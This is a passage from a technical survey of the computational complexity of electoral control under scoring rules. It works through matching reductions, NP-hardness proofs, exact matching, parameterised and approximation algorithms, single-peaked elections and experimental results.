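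Chavrimootoo and colleagues prove that, for adding voters, the two models give the same answer on every instance exactly when the voting rule never elects more than one winner. Two voters with opposite rankings of two candidates produce a tie under any scoring rule, so for every such rule the two problems differ on some instance. Their proof of the difference uses only an election with a tie, an empty pool and an add limit of 0. The theorem compares the answers, not the time needed to find them, so it is consistent with both problems being easy or both being NP-complete.

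### Fixed tie-breaking orders

Many real elections must produce one winner, and some break ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Then p must score more than every rival that comes before p in the order and at least tie with those that come after. This is the co-winner model if p is first in the order and the unique-winner model if p is last. In the first-last example, the chair must add two ballots if p comes before a and three if a comes before p.

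The algorithms handle any such tie-breaking order by lowering the limit by 1 only for rivals that come before p. In the reductions, raising p's score by δ can give the wrong result if δ equals the smallest lead a rival has over p in a failed attempt, because that rival then ties with p and the order may favour p. Instead lowering by δ the starting scores of only the rivals that come before p avoids this. The Borda election above doesn't need this change, because p never ties for first.

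## Rechecking the answer when the form of control changes

Which scoring rules are easy to control depends on what the chair can do. Under 3-approval, control by adding up to k voters is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the chair deletes voters instead, must add exactly k, or faces voters with different weights. Under 3-veto, control is hard by adding voters and easy by deleting them. If the chair only wants a particular candidate to lose, every scoring rule is easy to control. A tie for first place still counts as a win for p.

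### Deleting voters

In control by deleting voters, the chair tries to make p win by removing at most k of the ballots already in the election, rather than adding ballots from a pool.

Deleting a ballot takes αi points from the candidate in position i. Adding a ballot that gave this candidate −αi points would have the same effect, and the dual rule, which reverses the vector and changes the sign of every score, provides such ballots. The ballot to add is the deleted ballot read backwards. If the original vector is normalised, adding α1 to every score of the dual gives

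(α1, α1 − α(m−1), …, α1 − α2, 0).

The dual of t-approval is t-veto, and the dual of (3, 2, 0, …, 0) is (3, …, 3, 1, 0). Borda and the first-last rule are each their own dual.

Deleting voters under 3-veto is therefore like adding them under 3-approval, which is a matching problem. Suppose nine voters veto these sets of three candidates:

- {p, a, b}, {p, a, c}, {p, b, c} and {p, c, d}, once each
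- {p, b, d}, twice
- {a, c, d}, twice
- {a, b, d}, once

Then p and d have 6 vetoes each, and a, b and c have 5 each. With k = 2, the chair should delete two ballots that veto p, which leaves p with 4 vetoes. Then a, b and c can each lose one veto without beating p, and d can lose two. These capacities match those in the earlier 3-approval example, and the ballots that veto p correspond to the same edges, except that bd now appears twice. Deleting {p, a, b} and {p, c, d} leaves p, a, b and c with 4 vetoes each and d with 5, so p wins.

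Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved in 2016 that the dual rule always gives the right classification. For pure scoring rules, control by deleting voters is in P if, for all but finitely many numbers of candidates, the rule is equivalent to one of these:

- plurality or 2-approval
- 3-veto
- (α, …, α, α − β, 0) for fixed scores α ≥ β, which includes veto, 2-veto and the trivial rule
- the first-last rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0)

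The problem is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule. Running the earlier decision tree on the dual vector gives the answer. In terms of the original vector, the first test is whether third place earns more points than fourth-from-last place.

The limits on when the problem is easy again depend on how many rivals each ballot vetoes or approves. Under 3-veto, a ballot worth deleting vetoes p and two rivals, but under 3-approval it approves three rivals, so the chair has to choose triples of rivals.

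### Why hardness is more difficult to prove for deletion

Since no ballot is safe from deletion, a hardness proof has to use ballots that the chair would not want to delete.

For 3-approval, the hardness proof for deleting voters is simple. It reduces from the NP-complete version of 3-dimensional matching in which every element is in exactly three triples. For each triple, one voter approves its three elements. Two more voters each approve p and two dummies of their own, so every element has 3 points and p has 2. The chair may delete q ballots. For p to tie for first, each of the 3q elements must lose a point, so the q deleted ballots must cover all the elements without overlapping. Deleting a ballot that approves p would lower p's score without lowering any element's.

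If the elements appeared in different numbers of triples, the proof would need extra ballots to even out their scores. Extra ballots that approve three elements could break the proof, because the chair could delete them as if they were triples. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra avoid this in a related proof by using ballots that approve one element and two dummy candidates. Deleting one of these lowers the score of only one element, and the chair has too few deletions for that.

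Under rules such as Borda, a ballot changes nearly every candidate's score, so it is harder to make a ballot unattractive to delete. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor first consider a version of the problem in which some ballots are protected from deletion. This version is equivalent to adding voters under the dual rule, so its difficulty follows from the 2014 classification. They then remove the protection, using different methods for different rules because they found no single method that works for all of them. For (3, 2, …, 2, 0), for example, they replace the protected ballots with others that produce the same relative scores but that no successful chair would delete. They show that protecting some ballots never changes whether deletion is easy or hard.

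### Bribery

In bribery, someone, such as the chair, picks at most k voters and rewrites their ballots. This amounts to deleting up to k ballots and then adding the same number with any rankings. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that bribery is easy for exactly the same pure scoring rules as deletion.

The extra step can make the algorithms more complicated. Take the rule (0, …, 0, −2, −3), and suppose that after the deletions, a leads p by 4 points and b and c each lead p by 3. The briber has two ballots to write and ranks p first on both. The only solution is to rank a second-to-last on both ballots, b last on one and c last on the other. If the briber instead puts a, the strongest rival, last on one ballot, the remaining places cannot bring down both b and c.

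Hemaspaandra and Schnoor avoid such mistakes by first deciding only how often each rival should occupy each of the two penalised places. Dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one rival at a time, can find suitable numbers in polynomial time. As long as no rival needs more placements in total than there are ballots, Hall's theorem guarantees that these placements can be arranged into complete ballots.

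Small changes to the problem can make bribery hard. Under (2, …, 2, 1, 0), it becomes NP-complete if some voters refuse bribes, although protecting some ballots from deletion does not make deletion hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that when each voter has a price and the briber has a budget, bribery is in P under 2-veto but NP-complete under 3-veto. Without prices, a briber can concentrate on voters who veto p, each of whom vetoes only two rivals under 3-veto. With prices, the briber may need to bribe cheaper voters who veto three rivals.

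### Adding exactly k voters

A chair who needs a quorum may have to add exactly k voters instead of at most k. This requirement makes the control problem computationally hard for 3-approval.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra reduce from 3-dimensional matching. One registered voter approves p and two dummies. For each triple in the matching instance, the pool has a voter who approves its three elements, and the chair must add exactly q voters. Since p has 1 point and cannot gain more, p wins only if no element appears on two added ballots, which means the q added triples form a cover. If the chair could add *at most* q voters, the answer would always be yes, because p is already winning.

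Exact control is at least as hard as ordinary control by adding voters. A chair can succeed by adding at most k voters if and only if adding exactly i voters succeeds for some i from 0 to k, so an algorithm for the exact problem also solves the ordinary one. It also solves control by deleting voters, since deleting j of n ballots is the same as starting with an empty election and adding exactly n − j of them. A rule can therefore be easy for exact control only if it is easy for both adding and deleting. The rules that meet this condition are the trivial rule, plurality, 2-approval, veto, 2-veto and the first-last rule.

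Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra used this observation in 2023 to divide the pure scoring rules into three groups:

- For the trivial rule, plurality, 2-approval, veto and 2-veto, exact control is in P.
- For the first-last rule, it is equivalent to a problem called Exact Perfect Bipartite Matching.
- For every other rule, it is NP-complete, under a slightly more general type of reduction that can ask several questions and answers yes if any of them has the answer yes.

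2-approval stays easy because a ballot that doesn't approve p approves only two rivals, so it can be treated as an edge between them. If the pool has fewer than k supporters of p, the chair adds them all. The chair then needs a b-matching with enough edges to supply the remaining ballots, and can leave out any extra edges.

### The first-last rule and exact matching

Under the first-last rule, the chair cannot simply leave out surplus ballots, because each ballot both adds and subtracts a point. Suppose no voters are registered. Since the scores always add up to 0, p can win only if every candidate has 0 points at the end. The pool contains six ballots, written as before with only the first and last candidates:

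- b … a, c … b and a … c
- d … a, e … d and a … e

Each group of three ballots moves a point around a loop and leaves all scores unchanged. The chair can add 0, 3 or 6 ballots, but not 1, 2, 4 or 5.

Exact Perfect Bipartite Matching is the problem of deciding whether a bipartite graph with some red edges has a perfect matching that contains exactly r of them. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed in 2022 that this problem and exact control under the first-last rule reduce to each other.

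The reduction to a matching problem starts with the ballots that rank p first or last. Each rival a has the two vertices described earlier, a for last places and a′ for first places, so a ballot b … a becomes a red edge between a and b′. As many uncoloured edges as necessary join a and a′ to take up the remaining capacity. For a large enough constant M, a has capacity M + score(a) − score(p), and a′ has capacity M. An extra vertex x, joined to all the vertices a′, fills any capacity they have left.

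Suppose the matching uses L red edges at a and F red edges at a′, so the chair adds L ballots that rank a last and F that rank a first. The other edges at a, M + score(a) − score(p) − L of them, must all go to a′, which has room for only M − F. A perfect b-matching is therefore possible only if

score(a) + F − L ≤ score(p),

which means that a does not finish ahead of p. The number of red edges is the number of added ballots.

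In the earlier first-last example, a has 3 points, b and c have −2 each, and p has 1. With M = 4, the capacities are 6 for a, 1 each for b and c, 4 for x, and 4 for each of a′, b′ and c′. Adding the ballots b … a and c … a uses two of the six units at a. The other four go to a′ and use up its capacity.

#### Is exact matching easy?

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced exact matching in 1982 and conjectured that it was NP-complete. In 1987, Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for it, which makes NP-completeness very unlikely. The algorithm never reports a matching that does not exist. It can miss one that does, with a probability of at most one half per run, so 20 independent runs reduce this risk to less than one in a million.

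For bipartite graphs, such an algorithm can use a matrix with a row for each vertex in one group and a column for each vertex in the other. If two vertices share an edge, their cell contains a random number, multiplied by a variable y if the edge is red. All other cells contain 0. The determinant is a polynomial in y, and the coefficient of y^r has one term, positive or negative, for each perfect matching with exactly r red edges. The coefficient is 0 if there is no such matching; otherwise, the random numbers make it very unlikely that the terms cancel.

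Without random numbers, the terms can easily cancel. If three vertices are each joined to all three others by uncoloured edges and every cell contains 1, there are six perfect matchings, but three count as +1 and three as −1, so the determinant is 0.

For decades, nobody knew how to remove the randomness. The 2026 proof mentioned in the section on the first-last rule does so for bipartite graphs. It uses fixed numbers for which the relevant coefficient cannot be zero on certain basic graphs, and it breaks every other bipartite graph down into these. The number of steps in the resulting algorithm grows at most as the sixth power of the number of vertices. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument except for eight results, which have only conventional proofs. If these eight hold, exact control under the first-last rule is in P, and the three groups above become two.

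As of late 2026, it is still not known whether exact matching in general graphs is in P. In April, *Hardness, Tractability and Density Thresholds of finite Pinwheel Scheduling Variants* (2026) described exact matching as one of the few natural problems that have a fast randomised algorithm but are not known to be in P. In July, *Bounded-Support Additive Latin Transversals* (2026) still relied on the randomised algorithm. In August, *Complexity of induced subgraph isomorphism and maximum common induced subgraph* (2026) showed that a deterministic method for a related matching problem would give one for exact matching that is fast when there are few red edges. That result would be redundant if exact matching in general graphs were known to be in P.

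### Replacing voters

In a parliament, the total number of votes may be fixed, and changing it could reveal the chair's interference. In control by replacing voters, the chair therefore swaps at most k registered voters for the same number from the pool.

Under the first-last rule, even replacing *at most* k voters is equivalent to Exact Perfect Bipartite Matching. To show that this is at least as hard as adding exactly k voters, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra add k pairs of new candidates, ai and bi. If p has s points, s + 1 new registered voters rank ai first and bi last for each i, so every ai is one point ahead of p. The pool has no ballots that rank any ai last, so the chair has to remove one of these ballots for each i. This uses all k replacements, and the k incoming ballots are the ones the chair would have added.

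#### Replacement under 2-approval

Replacement under 2-approval was the last open case in a large study of control by Erdélyi and colleagues in 2021. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra solved it with a matching algorithm that uses weights on the edges. In their example, the candidates are p, a, b and c, and the chair may replace up to three of the five registered voters:

| Ballot | Registered voters | Voters in the pool |
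|---|---|---|
| {p, b} | 2 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 1 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 2 |
| {p, a} | 0 | 1 |

At the start, b has 5 points, p and a have 2 each, and c has 1. The chair should keep both voters who approve p and add the one voter in the pool who does, which gives p 3 points. The question is then whether five of the nine voters, including at least two registered ones, can give p 3 points and no rival more than 3.

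Each voter is an edge, and each candidate has capacity 3. The candidates' total capacity is 12 and five ballots use 10, so an extra vertex with capacity 2, joined to each rival of p, uses the remaining 2. Registered voters' edges have weight 1, and all other edges have weight 0, so a maximum-weight perfect b-matching keeps as many registered voters as possible. Here the chair keeps the two {p, b} voters and adds the {p, a} voter and both {a, c} voters. Then p and a have 3 points each, and b and c have 2 each.

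This method works because the chair only needs to keep enough registered voters, so an algorithm can maximise their number. If the chair has to replace exactly k voters, the problem is equivalent to exact matching in general graphs, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra had shown the year before. Suppose a graph has 2v vertices and v red edges. Each red edge has a registered voter who approves its two ends, and each other edge has a voter in the pool who approves its two ends. One more registered voter approves p and an extra candidate. Since p can have only 1 point, p wins only if no vertex is on two ballots at the end. If p wins after the chair replaces exactly v − r voters, the edges of the remaining voters form a perfect matching with exactly r red edges. Proving that exact matching in bipartite graphs is in P does not settle the replacement problem, because the graph need not be bipartite.

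#### Replacement under other rules

Plurality is no harder than 2-approval, because giving each voter a private dummy candidate in second place turns a plurality election into a 2-approval election. For veto and 2-veto, the matching can consist of the voters that the chair leaves out, because each rival can lose only a certain number of vetoes if p is to win. The algorithm tries every possible final number of vetoes for p.

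Control by replacing voters is hard for 3-approval, by reduction from deleting voters. If every ballot in the pool approves three dummies of its own, replacing a voter has the same effect on the other candidates as deleting one. The dummies cannot overtake p, because they have 1 point each and a winner has at least 1 point as long as one original ballot remains. The same argument works for (α, β, 0, …, 0) with α > β > 0.

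Control by replacing voters is also hard for 3-veto, although control by deleting voters and bribery are easy. Suppose q + 1 registered voters all veto p and the same two other candidates, and the pool has a ballot for each triple that vetoes its three elements. If the chair replaces q voters, p has one veto left, so each of the 3q elements needs at least one, and the new ballots must form an exact cover. If the chair replaces fewer voters, p has more vetoes left than the new ballots can give to every element. Bribery is easier because the briber can write any ballots, not just those in the pool.

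### Weighted voters

Limiting the number of voters the chair may add or delete, rather than their total weight, makes sense if persuading a large shareholder takes one phone call, just as persuading a small one does. Faliszewski and colleagues also give the example of an academic department whose research groups always vote as blocks. A chair who schedules a meeting during one group's main conference deletes one voter, whose weight is the size of the group.

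Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, with weighted voters and a fixed number of candidates, control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both in P when the vector has at most two different scores and NP-complete when it has three or more. With three scores, adding a heavier voter can be worse for the preferred candidate p than adding a lighter one with the same ranking. Suppose that under Borda one voter of weight 1 ranks b > p > a, and the pool has two voters who rank a > p > b, with weights 1 and 2. Adding the lighter one makes all three candidates tie, while adding the heavier one instead makes a win.

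If the number of candidates can grow, the control problem is NP-complete for any rule that uses three different scores for even one number of candidates, because the fixed-number result applies at that number. That result does not cover the approval and veto rules, which use only two scores. Control is easy for plurality and veto, whether voters are added or deleted. For 2-approval it is easy only when adding voters, and for 2-veto only when deleting them. For 3-approval and 3-veto it is hard in both cases.

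Control stays easy with weights only if each useful ballot singles out just one rival. Under 2-approval, a ballot worth adding approves p and one rival, while a ballot worth deleting approves two rivals.

#### A disagreement about 2-approval

Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, under 2-approval, control by adding weighted voters is in P and control by deleting them is NP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra correctly list the adding case as easy in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*. But in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, and in their 2022 paper on randomised classes, they call it NP-complete and cite Faliszewski and colleagues.

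Their algorithm for adding voters keeps only the ballots that approve p. A ballot that approves both p and a rival c raises their scores equally, so p can catch up with c only through ballots that do not approve c. The algorithm therefore works out how many ballots approving c the chair can add with p still catching up, and keeps only that many of them, choosing the heaviest. It repeats this for every rival until no more ballots are discarded. If at least k ballots remain and p can still catch up with every rival, adding the k heaviest makes p win.

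Suppose a has 5 points, b and p have none, and k = 2. The pool has two ballots for {p, a}, with weights 6 and 4, and two for {p, b}, with weight 3 each. A {p, a} ballot does not reduce a's lead over p, and a {p, b} ballot reduces it by 3 points, so the chair must add both {p, b} ballots. The algorithm therefore discards the two {p, a} ballots, even though they are the heaviest in the pool. Adding the other two brings p and b to 6 points each, and p wins. Adding the two heaviest ballots instead would leave p 5 points behind a.

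The hardness proof for deletion needs only weights 1 and 2. It starts from the exact cover problem with q sets to choose from a list of n. Each set has two helper candidates, s and s′, and four ballots:

- weight 2: {s, s′}
- weight 1: {s, x}, {s, y} and {s′, z}, where x, y and z are the elements of the set

Extra ballots bring every element to 3 points and p to 2, while each set's helpers s and s′ have 4 and 3 points. The chair may delete n + 2q ballots. Each of the 3q elements must lose a point, which takes 3q deletions because no ballot approves two elements. Each set's helpers must also drop to 2 points, which the chair can achieve by deleting the set's heavy ballot or all three of its light ones. After the first 3q deletions, at most q sets can have both helpers down to 2 points, and each of the remaining n − q deletions can do this for only one more set. So exactly q sets must have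 lost all three light ballots, and these sets form a cover.

Without weights, the ballot {s, s′} would lower s by only 1 point, and the proof would fail. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that any two different weights are enough to make this problem NP-complete.

### Making a candidate lose

Because ties count as wins, destructive control succeeds only if some rival finishes strictly ahead of the target candidate t. The chair can therefore check the rivals one at a time. For each rival c, the chair ranks the ballots in the pool by how many more points they give c than t, then adds the top k, leaving out any that don't give c more points than t. Control is possible if this puts any rival strictly ahead of t.

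Suppose t has 10 points under Borda, a has 7 and b has 4. The pool has one ballot a > b > t and two ballots b > a > t, and at most k = 3 ballots can be added. On these ballots, a gains 2, 1 and 1 points on t, so adding all three gives a 11 points and t loses. Rival b finishes with only 9, but t loses if any one rival beats it.

The method is simple because the other rivals don't matter. To make p *win*, the chair has to keep every rival from beating p, and a ballot that helps against one may hurt against another. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that the greedy method works for adding and deleting weighted voters under every scoring rule. It also works if the chair must add exactly k voters, by taking the k best ballots even if some of the differences are negative. For replacement, the chair removes the ballots that most favor t over c and adds those that most favor c over t.

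### Rules and forms of control

The table covers constructive control with an unbounded number of candidates. "Hard" means NP-complete, and "matching" means equivalent to Exact Perfect Bipartite Matching. The deletion column also applies to bribery without weights or prices. In the two rows with α and β, α > β > 0. A dash marks a case that the results above do not settle.

| Rule | Add up to k | Delete up to k | Add exactly k | Replace up to k | Add, weighted | Delete, weighted |
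|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| 2-approval | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| 3-approval | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| (α, β, 0, …, 0) | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Veto | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| 2-veto | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| 3-veto | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
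| (α, …, α, α − β, 0) | Hard | Easy | Hard | – | Hard | Hard |
| First-last rule | Easy | Easy | Matching | Matching | Hard | Hard |
| Every other nontrivial pure rule | Hard | Hard | Hard | – | Hard | Hard |

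## Working with a rule that is hard to control

Even under a hard rule such as Borda or 4-approval, a chair usually has only one election to control. That election may have few candidates, a small limit k on added voters, or voters whose rankings follow a simple pattern.

### Few candidates: an integer program

With few candidates, an integer program avoids most of the work of trying every combination of ballot types.

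In a Borda election with candidates p, a and b, a ballot that ranks p last never helps p, so four types of ballot remain. Let x1 to x4 be the number of ballots of each type that the chair adds.

| Ballot | Variable | p's gain on a | p's gain on b | Number in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p > a > b | x1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p > b > a | x2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a > p > b | x3 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| b > p > a | x4 | 1 | −1 | 6 |

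Suppose a starts 9 points ahead of p, and b starts level with p. The chair succeeds exactly when whole numbers satisfy these conditions:

- x1 + 2x2 − x3 + x4 ≥ 9, so that p catches a
- 2x1 + x2 + x3 − x4 ≥ 0, so that p does not fall behind b
- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ k
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x4 ≤ 6

With k = 7, the solution is x1 = 1, x2 = 2, x3 = 0 and x4 = 4, which produces a three-way tie. With k = 6 there is no solution, because p gains 2 points on a from only two ballots and at most 1 point from each of the other four. The total is at most 8, which is too few.

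Adding the first two inequalities gives 3x1 + 3x2 ≥ 9, so the chair needs all three voters who rank p first. If b had also started 3 points ahead, the right-hand side would be 12, and p could not win under any add limit.

The same program works for any scoring vector, with one variable for each ballot type and one inequality for each rival. With m candidates there are at most m! variables, so Lenstra's algorithm solves the program in polynomial time for any fixed m. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* points out that the degree of this polynomial does not grow with m, as it would if we tried all combinations.

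A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates m if it can be solved in time f(m) times a fixed power of the input size. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* proves that control is fixed-parameter tractable in m for every voting system whose winners a suitable integer program can describe, even if the chair can add and delete voters and candidates and bribe voters all at once. With weighted voters, the control problem for Borda is NP-complete with just three candidates, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable in m unless P = NP. For weighted t-approval, however, *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017) proves that voter control is fixed-parameter tractable in m.

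The function f can be enormous, and *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) notes that an integer program with a bounded number of variables does not guarantee a practical algorithm. Under Borda, the number of ballot types that do not rank p last is 96 for five candidates and 35,280 for eight. But only types that occur in the pool need a variable, so a pool of 30 voters needs at most 30 variables. Under 4-approval with eight candidates, there are only 35 useful types, one for each set of three rivals approved along with p.

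### Few added voters

If k is small, the chair can test every set of at most k ballots. A pool of 100 ballots has about 167,000 such sets for k = 3, but more than 17 trillion for k = 10.

Under Borda, the exponent in this growth seems unavoidable because the problem is W[2]-hard in k, as reported earlier. Zhou and colleagues proved the same hardness for deleting voters, a question Liu and Zhu had left open.

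Control by adding voters becomes easier when each voter ranks at most t candidates and leaves the rest tied at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues showed that the problem is then fixed-parameter tractable in k and t combined, under three ways of scoring such ballots. It is still NP-hard for every fixed t of at least 3, so the difficulty comes from large values of k.

Short ballots help because only a few rivals can block an attempt to add voters. Under 4-approval, for example, a useful ballot approves p and three rivals. The chair first discards ballots that approve a rival with no room for another approval, then adds useful ballots greedily. If the chair gets stuck before adding enough, the added ballots approve fewer than 3k rivals, and every remaining useful ballot approves at least one of them. The chair can therefore guess which of these rivals appears on a ballot in the winning choice,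 and start again with that guess fixed. Each guess settles one approval. A winning choice has at most 3k approvals of rivals, so there are at most (3k)^(3k) sequences of guesses, however large the pool is.

This bound has little practical use. For k = 5, it is about 4 × 10^17, and trying every set of five ballots takes less computation until the pool has nearly 9,000 ballots.

### Adding more voters than necessary

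A chair with no strict limit on added voters may accept adding slightly more than the minimum. Faliszewski and colleagues define an h-approximation algorithm as one that finds a successful choice of voters whenever one exists and adds at most h times the minimum number. They gave polynomial-time approximation algorithms for t-approval and t-veto, even with weighted voters. For these rules it is easy to check whether the chair can succeed, because p can win exactly when p wins after the chair adds every useful ballot.

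When voters are unweighted, simple arguments give constant-factor approximations. For example, under 3-veto, let D be the total number of vetoes that the rivals still need. Each ballot supplies at most three of them, so the chair needs at least D/3 ballots. Adding one ballot for each missing veto takes at most D ballots, which is at most three times the minimum.

Under 4-approval, let D be the largest lead of any rival over p. The chair needs at least D ballots and can start with any D useful ones. If r of them approve a given rival, p gains D − r points on that rival, whose remaining lead is at most r. The D ballots contain 3D approvals of rivals, so the remaining leads add up to at most 3D. For each point of a rival's remaining lead, the chair adds one more useful ballot that does not approve that rival. The total is at most 4D ballots, which is at most four times the minimum.

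The guarantee is weaker in approval voting, where voters may approve any number of candidates. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that a polynomial-time algorithm can stay within a factor proportional to ln m, and that no such algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly unless P = NP. Their hardness proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering all elements with as few of the given sets as possible. Each set becomes a pool ballot that approves every candidate except the set's members. There are no registered voters, so p wins alone exactly when every rival is missing from at least one added ballot, meaning that the chosen sets cover all the elements.

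For some scoring rules, no polynomial-time approximation is possible within any factor unless P = NP. In the hardness proof for the club rule (5, 3, 1, …, 1, 0), the starting scores ensure that the chair can succeed only by adding exactly q ballots. If the chair added more, some element of X would be first twice and beat p, and if the chair added fewer, some element of Z would stay ahead of p. The proof therefore doesn't need the add limit, and it is NP-complete to decide whether *any* set of pool ballots makes p win. A polynomial-time approximation algorithm with any factor would answer that question.

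The same reasoning applies to the reductions for (2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0), (3, 1, …, 1, 0) and (3, 2, …, 2, 0), but not to the Borda reductions, because every pool ballot there ranks p first and extra ballots can only help p.

### Voters along one line

An election is single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on one line, the same for all voters, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. In politics, the line might run from left to right. Voters may have different favourites.

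Under 4-approval, each voter then approves four neighbouring candidates. Suppose the order around p is c3, c2, c1, p, d1, d2, d3. Only four kinds of ballot approve p:

- {c3, c2, c1, p}
- {c2, c1, p, d1}
- {c1, p, d1, d2}
- {p, d1, d2, d3}

The integer program has four variables regardless of the number of candidates, so even trying every combination takes at most (k+1)^4 tests. 3-veto is also easy, because the three candidates a voter vetoes must come from the ends of the line, which again allows only four kinds of ballot. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) proves that control by adding voters is also in P for approval voting with ballots of any length when preferences are single-peaked, whether or not ties count as wins.

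Real voters may not all be single-peaked along the same line. *On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences* (Yang, 2020) considers elections in which each voter is single-peaked along at least one of several lines. Under 4-approval, at most six rivals per line can appear on a ballot with p, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of lines. Another relaxation divides the candidates into groups and requires voters to be single-peaked only within each group. Control under 4-approval is then in P for two groups but NP-hard for three.

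Borda remains hard even when all ballots are single-peaked on the same line. Yang proved this in *On the Complexity of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections* with a reduction from exact cover that puts p in the middle of the line. For each element i from 1 to 3q, one candidate, li, sits at distance i to the left of p and another, ri, at distance i to the right. Every pool ballot ranks p first and then the pairs in order of distance, so li and ri take places 2i and 2i+1. Either order within a pair is consistent with the line.

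If a triple contains i, its ballot puts ri ahead of li, and p gains 2i − 1 points on ri. Otherwise, the ballot puts ri behind li, and p gains 2i points on ri. In the registered ballots, ri leads p by 2qi − 1 points, and the chair may add at most q ballots. For p to catch every ri, the chair must add q ballots whose triples share no elements, so these triples form an exact cover.

This works because a single-peaked Borda ballot still allows a separate choice for each pair, whereas a 4-approval ballot has only four useful forms. Yang showed that control under Borda is in P if every ranking is reversed, so that voters prefer candidates further from their least favourite.

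### Experiments

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. For control by adding voters, they tested Bucklin and fallback voting. Neither is a scoring rule, and the problem is NP-hard for both. Bucklin voting uses the smallest number k for which some candidate is ranked in the top k places on a majority of ballots. Fallback voting is a version in which voters rank only the candidates they approve.

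The experiments used elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates and the same range of voter numbers, with 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. The pool of additional voters was as large as the registered electorate, and the chair could add up to a third as many voters as were registered. In one model, all rankings were equally likely. In the other, called Two Mainstreams, each voter had a one-third chance of following each of two popular rankings and otherwise voted differently.

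The program tried sets of pool voters, starting with those who favoured p most, and stopped after ten minutes. The table shows the lowest and highest share of elections, across the 36 combinations, in which it found a successful set. It also shows the share of all 18,000 elections in which the program ran out of time.

| Rule and model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
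| Fallback, all rankings equally likely | 4% | 99% | 13% |
| Fallback, Two Mainstreams | 1% | 41% | 13% |
| Bucklin, all rankings equally likely | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| Bucklin, Two Mainstreams | 1% | 41% | 6% |

Rothe and Schend count a timeout as a failure, so their success rates are lower bounds. The rates rose with the number of voters and fell with the number of candidates.

The size of the add limit probably explains much of this. When all rankings are equally likely, gaps between candidates typically grow like the square root of the number of voters. For 128 voters that square root is about 11, and the chair could add 42 voters. With two mainstreams, the leading candidates' advantage grows in proportion to the electorate, so a third more voters may not be enough to overcome it.

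In the experiments on deleting voters, timeouts occurred whenever there were more than 32 voters, and Rothe and Schend report very similar results for adding voters. Elections with 64 or 128 voters made up only a third of the sample, so a substantial share of these larger elections remained undecided. The program could find a successful set of voters early, but it had to check every set to show that none worked, and there are about 10^34 ways to choose 42 voters from 128. A better algorithm might decide many of the undecided elections.

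### Does hardness protect an election?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed computational difficulty as a defence. Yang also argues that a chair who cannot work out which voters to add may give up. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra write in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* that computational complexity "may truly be the key" to defending elections from manipulation.

The main objection is that nearly all real elections under a hard rule may still be easy to control, since NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases. Cryptography, by contrast, needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Rothe and Schend suggest that the elections in hardness proofs have a complex structure that random elections are unlikely to share. *The Shield that Never Was* argues that many of the protections attributed to hardness never existed for single-peaked electorates. Bui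 and colleagues add that an attacker may accept adding slightly more voters than necessary.

These objections are much stronger for some scoring rules than for others. For 4-approval and 3-veto, simple approximations work and single-peaked preferences make control easy. Control under Borda stays hard when preferences are single-peaked, and also when the chair can add only a few voters. With only three or four candidates and equally weighted voters, none of these rules is a serious obstacle to a chair who knows the ballots. No experiment described here tested adding voters under a hard scoring rule, so the evidence about typical elections is indirect.

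An easy classification also does not mean that the chair will succeed. Under plurality, the chair can immediately find the best voters to add, but still fails if the pool has too few supporters of p.

### When the chair does not know every ballot

All these results assume that the chair knows every voter's full ranking. Reger, in *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information*, studied nine ways in which rankings may be partly unknown. In one, the chair knows the top and bottom of each ranking but not the order in between. The chair must choose voters who make p win whatever the missing parts are.

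Missing information about *registered* voters does not change whether control under t-approval or t-veto is easy. The chair credits p with only its certain points and each rival with every point it might have, then solves the usual problem with these scores.

Missing information about the *pool* can make an easy rule hard to control. Suppose that under 2-approval the chair knows that a pool voter ranks p first and one of x, y and z second, but not which one. The chair has to allow for any of the three receiving the point, so the ballot counts like one that approves p, x, y and z. Choosing such ballots is as hard as control under 4-approval. Reger proved that control becomes NP-complete for 2-approval in four of the nine models and for 3-approval in five.

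Both rules stay easy if the chair knows only the top of each ranking. Either the known part of a ballot shows every approval, or any rival might gain as much as p from the ballot, in which case the chair has no reason to add it. Plurality, veto and 2-veto stay easy in all nine models. Under 2-veto, the chair can rely only on vetoes that are certain, and each ballot has at most two, so the chair still faces an edge cover problem.

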